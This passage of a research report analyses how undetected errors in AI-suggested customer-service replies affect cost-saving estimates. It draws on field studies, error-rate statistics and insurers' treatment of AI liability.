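*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) reports a similar but milder pattern in technical support. The researchers studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered questions from small American businesses for a large software company. A tool based on GPT-3 gave 1,636 of them suggested replies, mainly from late 2020 onward. Apart from a small randomized pilot, managers chose who got the tool first, so the researchers compared how agents' results changed when they gained access. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour.

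The company had three measures of quality. The share of problems resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which was within the margin of error. Customer satisfaction, measured by surveys asking whether customers would recommend the agent, hardly changed. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. The most skilled agents' resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly, yet these agents followed more suggestions over time.

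An accepted error would have affected these figures only if it caused trouble fairly soon. The company used an algorithm to judge whether a problem was resolved, based on the chat text and the customer's later contacts. If an agent suggested a login fix that didn't work, the customer would probably say so or come back. But the most common topic was payroll and taxes, and an owner who filed the wrong form might not hear from the tax office for months. She might then call her accountant instead of the software company. The results on resolution and satisfaction also cover only some of the agents, because subcontractors didn't record quality consistently.

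Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, used a measure that ends even earlier. Between December 2020 and November 2021, a company gave its chat agents access to AI suggestions, adding agents in random order until all of them had it. The main outcomes were how fast agents replied and how positive customers' messages sounded. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the experiment covered 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Agents replied 22% faster and customers' tone improved, with larger gains for newer agents.

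A customer's tone can't reveal a false statement that she believes. If she has just read that her refund is on its way, she will sound pleased whether or not it is true. Tone did reflect some unsolved problems, since it barely improved when customers complained repeatedly about things like failed deliveries, but those customers already knew from experience that the problem kept coming back. The researchers warn that AI may give misleading suggestions if it doesn't adapt to what the customer wants.

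### What agents noticed at a power company

Interviews with agents can uncover errors that company statistics don't record. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 agents at a call center of Guangxi Power Grid, a Chinese electricity company. The center's software transcribes calls live and fills in parts of the form that agents complete for each call. Agents valued the help, and one said he couldn't do without it when customers gave long addresses.

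They also described many faults. The software broke phone numbers into pieces, confused words that sound alike and struggled with strong accents. In calls longer than half an hour, it might transcribe only the first 10 or 15 minutes. It also chose the local supply unit for a job based on the address. A team leader said that if agents accepted the default without checking, "there will be many errors".

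If an agent missed a wrong address, the job could go to the wrong unit, and the customer might notice only that help was slow to arrive. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because the researchers visited one site and didn't analyze its logs, and agents can describe only the errors they noticed. Much of the software's output also goes into the company's records rather than into replies. But the interviews show that the software produces wrong output in live work and that agents spend time correcting it.

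### Why ratings and repeat contacts miss errors

Customers rated only about 15% of the Taobao chats, and they gave those ratings after the chat ended. In the earlier example, the customer who hears that she has 60 days to return her coat has no reason to complain that day. She may even rate the chat higher than if she had heard the correct limit of 30 days, because 60 days is better news. The company turns her away on day 45, long after the rating and the three-day count of repeat contacts were recorded.

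A customer who believes a false refusal may never contact support again, while many customers return for reasons unrelated to a wrong answer. On Taobao, 38% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days, so a small number of additional contacts caused by wrong answers would be hard to detect.

The Taobao experiment could have missed harm from accepted errors. Suppose that 2% (an invented rate) of its roughly 117,000 chats with a used suggestion contained an accepted error, so about 2,300 customers received a wrong reply. If half of them came back within three days because of it, repeat contacts in these chats would rise by one percentage point, which is within the margin of error of about 1.8 points in either direction for the effect of use. If the error also made each affected customer who left a rating take off two stars, the average rating would fall by 0.04 points,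 compared with a margin of about 0.15.

Ratings and repeat contacts can also give different impressions of the same service. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a second Taobao experiment, from August 2024, in which AI answered some customers directly while human agents supervised and could take over. In chats the AI was eligible to handle, ratings fell substantially, but the share of customers who returned within seven days barely changed. Ratings may mostly reflect how a conversation felt, repeat contacts may respond only weakly to quality, or both.

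None of this shows that suggestions harmed customers in these trials. The rate of accepted errors may have been far below 2%, and some agents may have sent fewer wrong replies than they would have without the suggestions.

### Could suggestions prevent more errors than they cause?

Agents without AI also give wrong answers. A new agent who doesn't know the rule for final sales may guess or pick the wrong prepared reply. The harm from agent assistance therefore depends on the excess error rate, which is the share of wrong replies with the tool minus the share without it. If suggestions correct more mistakes than they introduce, this rate is negative.

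Several results make that plausible for newer agents. In the technical support study, less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. Agents with two months' experience who used AI performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Some may have learned from the suggestions, because agents who had followed them closely still handled chats faster when the system was down. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured only speed during these outages, so the agents may not have become more accurate. In medicine, cardiologists who used AI made fewer significant errors than those who worked alone, even though the AI sometimes invented things.

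The benefit is probably smaller for experienced agents because they make fewer mistakes. Ni and colleagues studied only agents in their first year, so their average results may overstate the benefit for a company whose staff stay longer.

A net effect of zero could also hide a change in the kinds of errors customers receive. Suppose suggestions prevent three errors in every 100 chats and introduce three different ones. If agents used to misstate small shipping fees and now misstate refund deadlines, customers lose more money even though the number of errors is the same.

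To find out, someone who didn't know which agents had AI would have to read a random sample of replies from both groups and check them against the customers' orders and the company's policies. Ni and colleagues already had the text of the 2.56 million chats, but they would also have needed the order records, the policies in force at the time, and people to do the reading.

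## How can accepted errors be added to the cost model?

A blind audit of replies written with and without the tool would measure the excess error rate. One subtraction would then correct ENCS:

adjusted saving = ENCS − excess error rate × loss per error

The loss per error is the average cost of one wrong reply, no matter who bears it. Suppose the tool adds two wrong replies per 1,000 messages and each one costs $10. The extra errors cost 2 cents per message, so GPT-3's saving of 4.24 cents at the retailer falls to 2.24 cents.

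ENCS is a saving per message, so the excess error rate has to be per message too. Researchers often report errors per conversation, as T-Tech did for its chatbot. According to Howell and colleagues, the retailer handled about 15,000 conversations a month and its agents sent about 100,000 messages, or nearly seven per conversation. One extra wrong reply in every 100 conversations would therefore be an excess error rate of 0.15%.

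### Which replies contain the extra errors

Agents can send a wrong reply whether they use a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and they would have sent some wrong replies without the tool:

excess error rate = P(U) × e_U + P(E) × e_E + P(I) × e_I − e_0

Each P is the same share as in ENCS, and each e is the proportion of those replies that are wrong. The last term, e_0, is the proportion of replies that agents would have got wrong unaided. The example below uses the case study's shares for GPT-3 and invented error rates.

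| What the agent did | Share of replies | Wrong replies in this group | Wrong replies as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the suggestion unchanged | 69% | 2% | 1.38% |
| Edited it | 14% | 3% | 0.42% |
| Ignored it and wrote a reply | 17% | 1% | 0.17% |
| Total | 100% | – | 1.97% |

If the agents would have got 1.5% of replies wrong without the tool, the excess error rate is 0.47%. A company that blamed the tool for every wrong reply would overstate its harm about fourfold.

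In the first group, every wrong reply is an accepted error. The second group also includes mistakes that agents added while editing. The third group contains only the agents' own mistakes, but its error rate can't be used as e_0. Agents may ignore suggestions mostly on unusual questions, where they make more mistakes, or on questions they know so well that they don't need help. The unaided rate has to be measured on a similar mix of messages that agents answered without the tool.

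A less experienced team could get the opposite result. If its agents got 3% of replies wrong unaided and the other rates stayed the same, the excess error rate would be −1.03%, meaning the tool would prevent about one wrong reply per 100 messages. At $5 per error, that would raise the saving by 5.15 cents a message, from 4.24 to 9.39 cents. The same $5 per error lowers the first team's saving to 1.89 cents, even though both teams have the same ENCS. Beginners would probably also miss more of the errors in suggestions, which would reduce the gain.

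One example of a negative rate comes from legal work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for default judgments met requirements such as a correct address for the debtor. Courts can grant these judgments when the person being sued doesn't respond. An AI tool raised the reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and shortened the work by 24% to 34%, depending on the requirement. An agent with a finished reply on the screen may not gain as much, because the reviewers' whole task was to find faults and the tool gave them citations to look up.

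### Errors that differ in severity

A single average loss works only if the tool doesn't change the mix of errors. Otherwise, each kind of error needs its own excess rate and its own loss, and the correction is the sum of the products:

adjusted saving = ENCS − (excess rate₁ × loss₁ + excess rate₂ × loss₂ + …)

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), a study of tennis umpires, uses a similar sum, with a separate rate and cost for each type of wrong call. It calculates the benefit of electronic review twice, first with the umpires' original error rates and then with their rates after they had adjusted to being reviewed. Agents may also adjust to a tool, so a company should measure their errors while they use it.

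Suppose a tool prevents one wrong shipping fee per 1,000 messages, which would have cost $4, and adds one wrong refund deadline, which costs $60. The overall excess error rate is zero, but the change in errors adds 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 cents to the average cost of a message, turning a saving of 4.24 cents into a loss of 1.36 cents.

Rare, serious errors can make up most of the total cost of accepted errors. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Other experts then graded the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that included insulting a customer and recommending fraud. Those tasks take hours, so the 3% may not apply to short replies. But if 3% of a company's accepted errors cost $1,000 each and the rest cost $5, the average loss would be about $35, and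 the rare errors would account for 86% of it.

### How much could each error cost the retailer?

A company that doesn't know its loss per error can calculate the loss at which the tool stops saving money:

break-even loss = ENCS ÷ excess error rate

The table applies this to GPT-3's 4.24-cent saving and the retailer's 1.2 million messages a year. The error rates are illustrative, because nobody measured the retailer's.

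| Excess error rate | Extra wrong replies per year | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,200 | $42.40 |
| 0.5% | 6,000 | $8.48 |
| 1% | 12,000 | $4.24 |

Suppose each extra error leads to one more contact, at the $7.80 average from Deloitte Digital's survey, and does no other damage. At an excess error rate of 0.5%, these contacts cost 3.9 cents per message, which is nearly all of the saving. At 1%, the retailer loses about $43,000 a year. If each error instead cost the retailer $60, because it had to refund a coat and resell it at a discount, an excess rate of 0.07% would cancel the saving.

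The comparison with $7.80 is slightly biased against the tool, because the companies in that survey probably pay their agents more than $10 an hour. At the median American retail wage, the saving is about 8.5 cents, and the tool could add errors to 1.1% of messages before the repeat contacts cost more than it saved. A company should use its own wages to calculate both the saving and the cost of repeat contacts.

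The result also depends on whose losses the company includes. If it counts only its own, the adjusted saving shows whether the tool saves the company money. To judge whether the tool does more good than harm, the company would also have to count customers' losses, minus any refunds, which it has already counted as its own.

If the excess error rate is zero or negative and ENCS is positive, the tool is profitable however much an error costs. If both are negative, the tool is profitable only when the loss per error is above the break-even value. The retailer would have lost an estimated 1.56 cents a message on the version of GPT-3 with extra training. If that model had prevented one error per 1,000 messages, it would have been worth buying if an error cost more than $15.60.

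### The cost of real checking

A company could try to lower the excess error rate by telling agents to check more carefully. At $10 an hour, each extra second of reading costs 0.28 cents, so about 15 extra seconds on every message would use up GPT-3's whole saving. A higher wage hardly changes this limit, which is 17 seconds at the retail wage, because it raises both the value of the time saved and the cost of checking.

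The 30 seconds of checking in the earlier example would be well over this limit. If agents spent that long on every suggestion, the retailer would lose money unless the tool also prevented enough of the agents' own errors.

The extra seconds agents spend checking belong in the ENCS timings, where they reduce the time saved. Subtracting them separately as well would count them twice. At $10 per error, a second of checking on every message pays for itself if it prevents at least 2.8 wrong replies per 10,000 messages.

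### A few errors can change the ranking

The compressed GPT-2 model's ENCS was 0.23 cents per message higher than GPT-3's, mainly because its suggestions cost almost nothing to generate. At a loss of $10 per error, this advantage would disappear if GPT-2 led to 2.3 more accepted errors per 10,000 messages than GPT-3, or about 276 more a year. At $50 per error, 55 more a year would erase it.

The case study did not measure correctness, so it gives no evidence about which model would have led to more errors. A test on 287 conversations could not have detected such a small difference anyway.

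Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, showed how the best model changes with the price put on errors. They added up the cost of generating an answer, a charge for the time it takes, and a "price of error" whenever the answer is wrong. They compared six models on 500 of the hardest questions from a mathematics test. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question.

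Zellinger and Thomson report in their results section that, when waiting cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.20, although their abstract gives the threshold as $0.01. When waiting cost up to $5 a minute, the threshold was about $10. They conclude that companies should usually buy the most powerful model available, because errors are likely to cost them far more than the model does.

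That advice is less certain to hold for agent assistance. The experiment charged every wrong answer the full price of an error, but a human agent may catch a wrong suggestion before it does any damage. Agents may also check less when the model is more accurate. Still, when suggestions cost a cent or less each, a fairly small reduction in accepted errors can justify a more expensive model.

They also estimate the cost of an error by multiplying a malpractice payment of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which they put at 1 in 1,500. The result, $333 per error, excludes the harm to patients who never sue.

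### How other frameworks treat errors

Lijo's "break-even defect cost" is much like the break-even loss. It is the time saved per task divided by the excess error rate. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and adds three defects per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. The method comes from health economics, where researchers divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it produces and leave others to decide whether the price is acceptable.

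For the retailer, a saving of 19.2 seconds and an excess error rate of 0.5% would give a break-even defect cost of 64 minutes, or $10.67 at $10 an hour. The break-even loss in the table above is lower, at $8.48, because ENCS also subtracts the price of the suggestion, which Lijo reports separately.

He applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in how to instruct it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. The AI therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task and added 24.5 wrong answers per 100 tasks. At those rates, it saves time overall only if fixing a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes on average. That is little longer than doing the original task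 without AI, and a fix seems unlikely to be that quick if a client has already acted on the answer.

The AI reviewer whose instructions understated the error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief. Given how many errors it missed, this would save time overall only if each missed error lost less than about 95 minutes. The loss given in its instructions was 600 minutes.

Lijo's measure requires auditing finished work done both with and without AI. It includes the errors people make unaided, which most other frameworks leave out. It does not separate serious errors from trivial ones, and Lijo acknowledges that he has not measured what a defect costs.

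Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, ask a different question, which is how much a correct answer costs. They divide the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If a suggestion costs 1.09 cents and is right 95% of the time, the cost per correct suggestion is 1.15 cents. For a small model whose suggestions cost 0.0011 cents and are right 80% of the time, it is 0.0014 cents. The small model looks more than 800 times cheaper, although one in five of its suggestions is wrong.

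The division makes sense if someone recognizes each failure at no cost and tries again. Nobody recognizes an accepted error, so the calculation leaves it out. Zellinger and Thomson also object that the formula treats attempts as independent, when a model that gets a particular question wrong may keep getting it wrong.

Erol and colleagues demonstrated the problem themselves by telling a small model to guess at random on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The model cost about $0.0002 per correct answer. The lowest cost for a model that tried to answer was $8.07, which includes the cost of an expert for questions the model never got right. They suggest excluding models that guess or adding a penalty for failed attempts.

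They also tested models on 16 simulated airline and retail service tasks. They assumed a human would take six minutes per task at $20.59 an hour, which comes to $2.06 per task. The cheapest single model, GPT-4o, lowered the expected cost to $1.22, with the human available as an alternative. Erol and colleagues explain how a company could add a reviewer's pay and the losses from mistakes such as a misbooked flight, but their own results include neither. The results also don't cover arrangements in which people and AI work together.

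*GDPval* does include a reviewer. An expert examines the model's work and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected cost = model + review + (1 − w) × human

Here w is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the expert's. The average task cost $361 for an expert to do and $86 to review, and GPT-5's work beat the expert's 39% of the time. Without review, GPT-5 looked 474 times cheaper than the expert. When an expert reviewed its one attempt and redid the task if necessary, using GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper. But the formula assumes that the expert never approves bad work, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that it "does not capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes".

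At least one business case subtracts the cost of errors. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) estimates the savings from AI systems that handle requests without a human. It assumes that 3% of their actions are wrong and that each error costs twice as much as the human work it replaced. It therefore subtracts €101,342 from gross savings of €1.69 million.

Under these assumptions, errors always cost 6% of the gross savings, whether the system tells customers about opening hours or moves their money. Errors alone would cancel the savings only if half of all actions were wrong. A fixed multiple of the labor saved is a poor estimate of the loss, because a wrong refund deadline can cost hundreds of times the few cents of typing that a suggestion saves.

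| Framework | Reviewer's time | Price of the model | Loss from errors that get through | Errors people make unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lijo | Yes | Separately | As a break-even | Yes |
| Erol and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Zellinger and Thomson | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* | Yes | Yes | As a fixed share of savings | No |

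### When is the simpler formula good enough?

One could defend ENCS as a way to compare tools rather than forecast profit. Every tool leads to some accepted errors, and if these are equally costly for two tools, the missing term cancels out. A company choosing between two hosting services for the same model, with the same screen and agents, can reasonably use ENCS alone.

The defense also works when the gap in ENCS is large compared with any plausible difference in errors. The compressed GPT-2 had an ENCS 6.03 cents a message higher than the version of GPT-3 with extra training. At $10 per error, the larger model would have to prevent about 60 more errors per 10,000 messages to close that gap, which would be impossible if GPT-2 led to fewer than 60. At $100 per error, as might be the case at a bank, preventing about six more would be enough.

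A company that has measured each tool's errors but doesn't know the loss per error can repeat the comparison for a range of losses. *DATUM* (2026) does this for a system that uses language models for spatial reasoning and refers some cases to people. It varies the loss per missed error from 1 to 200 times the cost of a manual review. The system was cheaper than the other automated methods over nearly the whole range, so a buyer choosing among them would not need to know the exact loss. Whether the system was cheaper than having people review everything depended on the loss.

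The same limit applies to ENCS. Even if it ranks two tools correctly, it can't show that the better one is worth having, because the errors that cancel out when comparing the tools with each other remain when comparing either tool with agents working alone.

ENCS is least suitable for comparing ways of reviewing suggestions. Suppose a company tests a screen that makes agents spend eight seconds opening the customer's order before they can send a delivery date. If the company used the screen for every message, ENCS would fall by 2.2 cents, however many false dates the agents caught. At $10 per error, the screen would be worth using if it prevented more than 22 wrong replies per 10,000 messages, but a company that looked only at ENCS would reject it.

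## Why is the cost of accepted errors hard to estimate?

Calculating the adjusted saving requires only two numbers beyond ENCS: the excess error rate and the loss per error. Both are hard to measure, partly because the most expensive errors may be very rare and partly because the company never learns of many errors.

### Rare errors need large samples

Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen replies and finds no errors. The error rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.1%, each reply would have a 99.9% chance of being right, so the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. At any higher rate, that chance would be even lower. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

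After n clean audits, the upper bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After 60 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out only rates above 5%.

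The rule assumes that the auditor never misses an error. If she misses half of them, finding none in 3,000 replies shows only that the rate is below about 0.2%. The estimate is still imprecise if she finds a few errors. Three errors in 3,000 replies suggest a rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%.

The excess error rate is even harder to estimate, because it is the difference between two small numbers. Suppose agents get 1.5% of replies wrong without the tool and 2% wrong with it. A company would have to audit about 10,800 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the tool raised the rate only to 1.6%, which can still be enough to cancel the retailer's saving, the company would have to audit about 240,000 from each.

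### One expensive error

Suppose that one of the retailer's 1.2 million messages each year causes a $100,000 loss, perhaps because an agent wrongly told a parent that a child car seat was not under a safety recall. That message adds 8.3 cents to the average cost per message, about twice what GPT-3 saved. A random audit of 3,000 messages has a 1 in 400 chance of including it. Even if the audit did include it, the auditor might record it as one more wrong answer about a product, because the text doesn't show what the parent did next.

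The cost of such errors may not show up in the company's accounts either. If they happen at random, once a year on average, 37% of years will have none. The 3/n rule applies to years as well as replies, so the company would need three years without such a loss to be 95% confident that the average is no more than one a year.

Even if a company knew its average loss, that figure could mislead it. The table compares two hypothetical tools, each with errors that cost the retailer an average of $20,000 a year.

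| | Many small errors | One rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | About 2,000 errors a year at $10 each | A 1% chance each year of losing $2 million |
| Average loss per year | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss not exceeded in 95% of years | About $21,000 | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | About $21,000 | $400,000 |

On average, either tool leaves the retailer about $31,000 better off each year, but the second could cost it 39 years of savings in an afternoon. Risk managers tell such cases apart with tail measures, which describe the worst outcomes. Value at risk, in the third row of the table, makes the second tool appear to cost nothing because the disaster is rarer than 1 in 20. Expected shortfall, in the last row, includes the disaster.

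Expected shortfall gives the company a reason to ask whether it could pay for a bad year and whether its customers could recover from one. It does not make up for missing data, because someone still has to know or guess whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 0.1%.

### The same mistake in thousands of replies

The 3/n rule assumes that each reply is right or wrong independently of the others. AI suggestions often aren't independent, because many are based on the same help page. If the retailer shortens its return period and nobody updates that page, every suggestion about return deadlines may be wrong until somebody notices.

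The retailer's agents send about 100,000 messages a month. If 2% of those state the return deadline and the page stays out of date for two months, the software produces 4,000 wrong suggestions. If agents catch half, 2,000 customers get the wrong deadline. An audit from the month before the change would not have included any of these errors.

Correlation also makes an audit less informative than its size suggests. For 3,000 replies spread evenly over 100 topics, statisticians estimate the effective number of independent replies as

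3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × ρ)

where 29 is the number of other replies on the same topic, and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster by topic, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the replies on a topic are right or all are wrong). At ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 replies are worth about 770, and a clean audit supports a bound of roughly 0.4% instead of 0.1%. At ρ = 1 they are worth only 100, and the bound is 3%.

Lijo's experiment with financial briefs could not measure an AI model's error rate precisely. The model drafted 140 briefs without any errors of its own, which would put its error rate below 2.1% if the briefs were independent. But they covered only 20 sets of companies, so he calls that assumption generous. If the briefs about each set were either all right or all wrong, the bound would be about 14%.

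Agents without AI read the same help pages and can repeat the same outdated rule, so some of this harm would happen without AI. A repeated error is also easier to fix than 2,000 unrelated ones, because once one customer complains, the company can correct the page and write to everyone who received the wrong deadline.

### Estimates that go out of date

An auditor who checks 50 replies a day needs 60 working days, about three months, to check 3,000. If the vendor replaces the model in that time, the early audits cover software that agents no longer use. A new policy can also make correct suggestions wrong without any change to the model, and agents' habits can change too. The share of chats in which agents sent an unedited suggestion was still rising when the four-week Taobao experiment ended.

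Results from a pilot may not apply to the wider company, because agents who know they are being studied may check suggestions more carefully than usual. If 8% of suggestions are wrong, and agents catch 75% of those errors in the pilot but only 35% after launch, accepted errors rise from 2% of suggestions to 5.2%. Even at $1 per error, the increase would cost 3.2 cents a message, or three quarters of GPT-3's saving.

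The bias could also go the other way. Agents who volunteer to try an AI tool may be the ones who like AI, and in the greenhouse-gas experiment, people who liked AI caught fewer errors than skeptics did.

Planting errors for agents to find is quicker than waiting for real ones, but the catch rate depends on which errors the researcher plants. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures copied from another company and between 44% and 67% of the other kinds of error. Copying a figure left a telltale duplicate in the draft.

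### Errors without a report or a price

Suppose the retailer receives 30 complaints a year about wrong replies. If one in ten affected customers complains, agents sent 300 wrong replies, which cost $2,400 at $8 per error. If one in 100 complains, agents sent 3,000, which cost $24,000. The complaints don't show which rate is correct. The customers who complain are also unrepresentative, because all of them discovered the error and some lost more than average.

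Other harms are visible but have no agreed price, such as the half hour a customer spends sorting out a wrong reply. That time is worth $10.77 at the median wage of an American customer-service representative, which is $21.53 an hour. With an excess error rate of 0.5%, customers' lost time alone would cost 5.4 cents a message, which is more than GPT-3 saved. A company that values the same half hour at nothing would conclude that the tool saves money, and a larger audit could not settle that disagreement. A spoiled surprise or a sleepless night about a tax bill is even harder to price.

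### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Insurers have to price the risks they cover, and they lose money if the price is too low, so the insurance market is a rough test of whether anyone can estimate the cost of AI errors.

The Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. It found that there is too little data on past losses to estimate how often they occur, that the maximum loss could be enormous, and that losses tend to hit many customers at once. Insurers also know less about a company's AI than the company does, and the businesses keenest to buy cover tend to be those that have already had severe failures.

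For years, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they may have covered AI errors by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Over 60% of the medium and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed they already had insurance for generative AI, but some may since have lost that coverage.

In 2025, the American insurer Berkley introduced what it called an "absolute" exclusion for three kinds of specialist liability insurance, including errors and omissions insurance, which pays for professional mistakes. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the full wording, which excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone and specifically lists promises made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent.

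Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that AIG and Great American also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions. But PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* notes that AIG said in November 2025 that it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. An insurer that files for an exclusion wants the option of refusing a risk but may not use it.

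Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions to general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy. The exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, when these arise from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July, one of the people who wrote the exclusions didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. The exclusions could matter a great deal to the retailer that gave the wrong answer about the car seat. They would make little difference to the customer with the coat, whose loss is purely financial and probably outside such a policy anyway.

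Armilla, a startup that sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched dedicated AI liability cover in April 2025. According to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times article, the policy did not pay out for a single mistake unless the AI had also performed worse than the insurer initially expected, for example by giving correct information 85% of the time, down from 95%. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss on Moffatt's fare only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. The article also quotes a broker who said that a general technology policy worth $5 million might pay no more than $25,000 for AI-related claims.

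By January 2026, Armilla (2026) was offering up to $25 million of cover per company, which it described as "all risks". The insured losses included customers' financial losses from hallucinations, inaccuracies and declining performance. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* includes an illustrative claim in which a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist and customers bring a class action. The insurance pays the settlement and agreed legal costs above the deductible (the part of a loss that the company bears itself), up to $5 million per model.

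HSB, part of the reinsurance group Munich Re, sells AI liability cover to small and medium-sized businesses. It advertises protection against injury, property damage and advertising claims, which the new standard exclusions can remove from coverage. It does not list financial loss from a wrong answer.

### When an agent sends the message

Most of these examples involve AI that acts alone. In agent assistance, a person approves the text, and it is less clear which terms apply.

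Berkley's exclusion almost certainly still applies. It names the "dissemination of any content or communications using Artificial Intelligence", which fairly describes an agent sending a suggestion, and it separately excludes claims about inadequate AI training. In *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh warn that insurers could use broad exclusions even when a human made the final decision and AI played a negligible part. They also note that some professional policies cover only services that natural persons provide. Under such a policy, having an agent send the reply might help the company's claim.

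A company is better placed if its policy doesn't mention AI. In *When AI gets it wrong, the company holds the bag* (Urosevic, 2026), Paige Cheasley, a broker at Gallagher, says professional liability insurance should generally still cover a wrong answer that staff reached using AI, much as it would cover a spreadsheet mistake. As of June 2026, she had not seen a specific AI exclusion in a commercial policy. But research by the broker Willis, cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, found that professional liability insurers had already moved to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions by January 2026. The two accounts may describe different markets, but a company would be unwise to assume that either describes its own policy.

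Armilla's original trigger, a decline in the model's performance, fits agent assistance poorly. The cover extended beyond chatbots, since the Financial Times article mentions AI that gives wrong information to employees. But if human agents start to catch fewer errors, more errors reach customers even though the AI performs as before, and the policy would pay nothing. The broader cover Armilla now advertises might pay, depending on its wording.

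Insurers have started asking professional firms about staff training and human-in-the-loop protocols, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan. A written protocol is easy to supply, but it doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch.

An insurer has evidently been willing to price part of this risk, within limits and after examining each AI system, which is some evidence that the cost is not unknowable. But the premium is a poor estimate of the loss per error. A $120 refund would probably fall below the deductible, and customers who never discover an error make no claim. The insurer also caps its payout, so the premium leaves out the most extreme losses.

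### Working without a reliable estimate

A company can still calculate with a range instead of a single figure. If it believes the excess error rate is between 0.05% and 0.5%, and the average error costs between $3 and $15, GPT-3's adjusted saving ranges from a gain of 4.1 cents a message to a loss of 3.3 cents. This assumes the true values are inside those ranges, but a rare $100,000 error could easily push the average cost above $15.

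Combining two cautious figures also gives a very cautious result, a problem *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about with the 3/n rule. If a company uses 95% upper bounds for both figures and the estimates are independent, the chance that both bounds are too low is only 1 in 400. The rule gives a limit that the error rate probably doesn't exceed, so a buyer who treats that limit as a best guess may reject a good tool.

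A company can use scenarios to estimate possible losses without knowing how likely they are. In the example of the outdated help page, 2,000 customers received the wrong deadline. If a tenth of them acted on it and each cost the retailer $60, the loss would be $12,000, nearly a quarter of a year's savings. The company can then consider whether it could tolerate that loss and how quickly it would notice. But a scenario is only useful if somebody thinks of the right accident, and it can't show whether the tool saves money on average.

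A company can also use a clean audit to calculate the break-even loss. If the retailer found no errors in 3,000 audited replies, it could assume the highest error rate consistent with that result, 0.1%, and attribute every error to the tool. The tool would pay for itself if the average error cost less than $42.40. This assumes that the audited replies were independent and resemble future ones. The retailer would also have to judge the risk of severe losses, since a single $100,000 error among 1,200 errors would add $83 to the average.

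The company could also introduce the tool in stages, starting with questions where a mistake does little harm and a small share of its traffic. If only 5% of messages had gone through the software, the outdated help page would have misled about 100 customers instead of 2,000. But results from one stage may not hold in the next, where the questions may be harder and the agents less careful. A small rollout also makes it harder to learn about rare disasters. An error that happens once a year at full traffic would happen about once in 20 years at 5%, so the company would learn almost nothing about it from a first year without one.

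## Which checks catch errors before a reply is sent?

A company can start trying to prevent accepted errors before it knows precisely what they cost. It can change what agents see on the screen, run an automatic checker on each suggestion, or have a second person approve the reply. Researchers have tested versions of all three, though mostly on online workers and doctors rather than customer-service agents.

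### Making people think first

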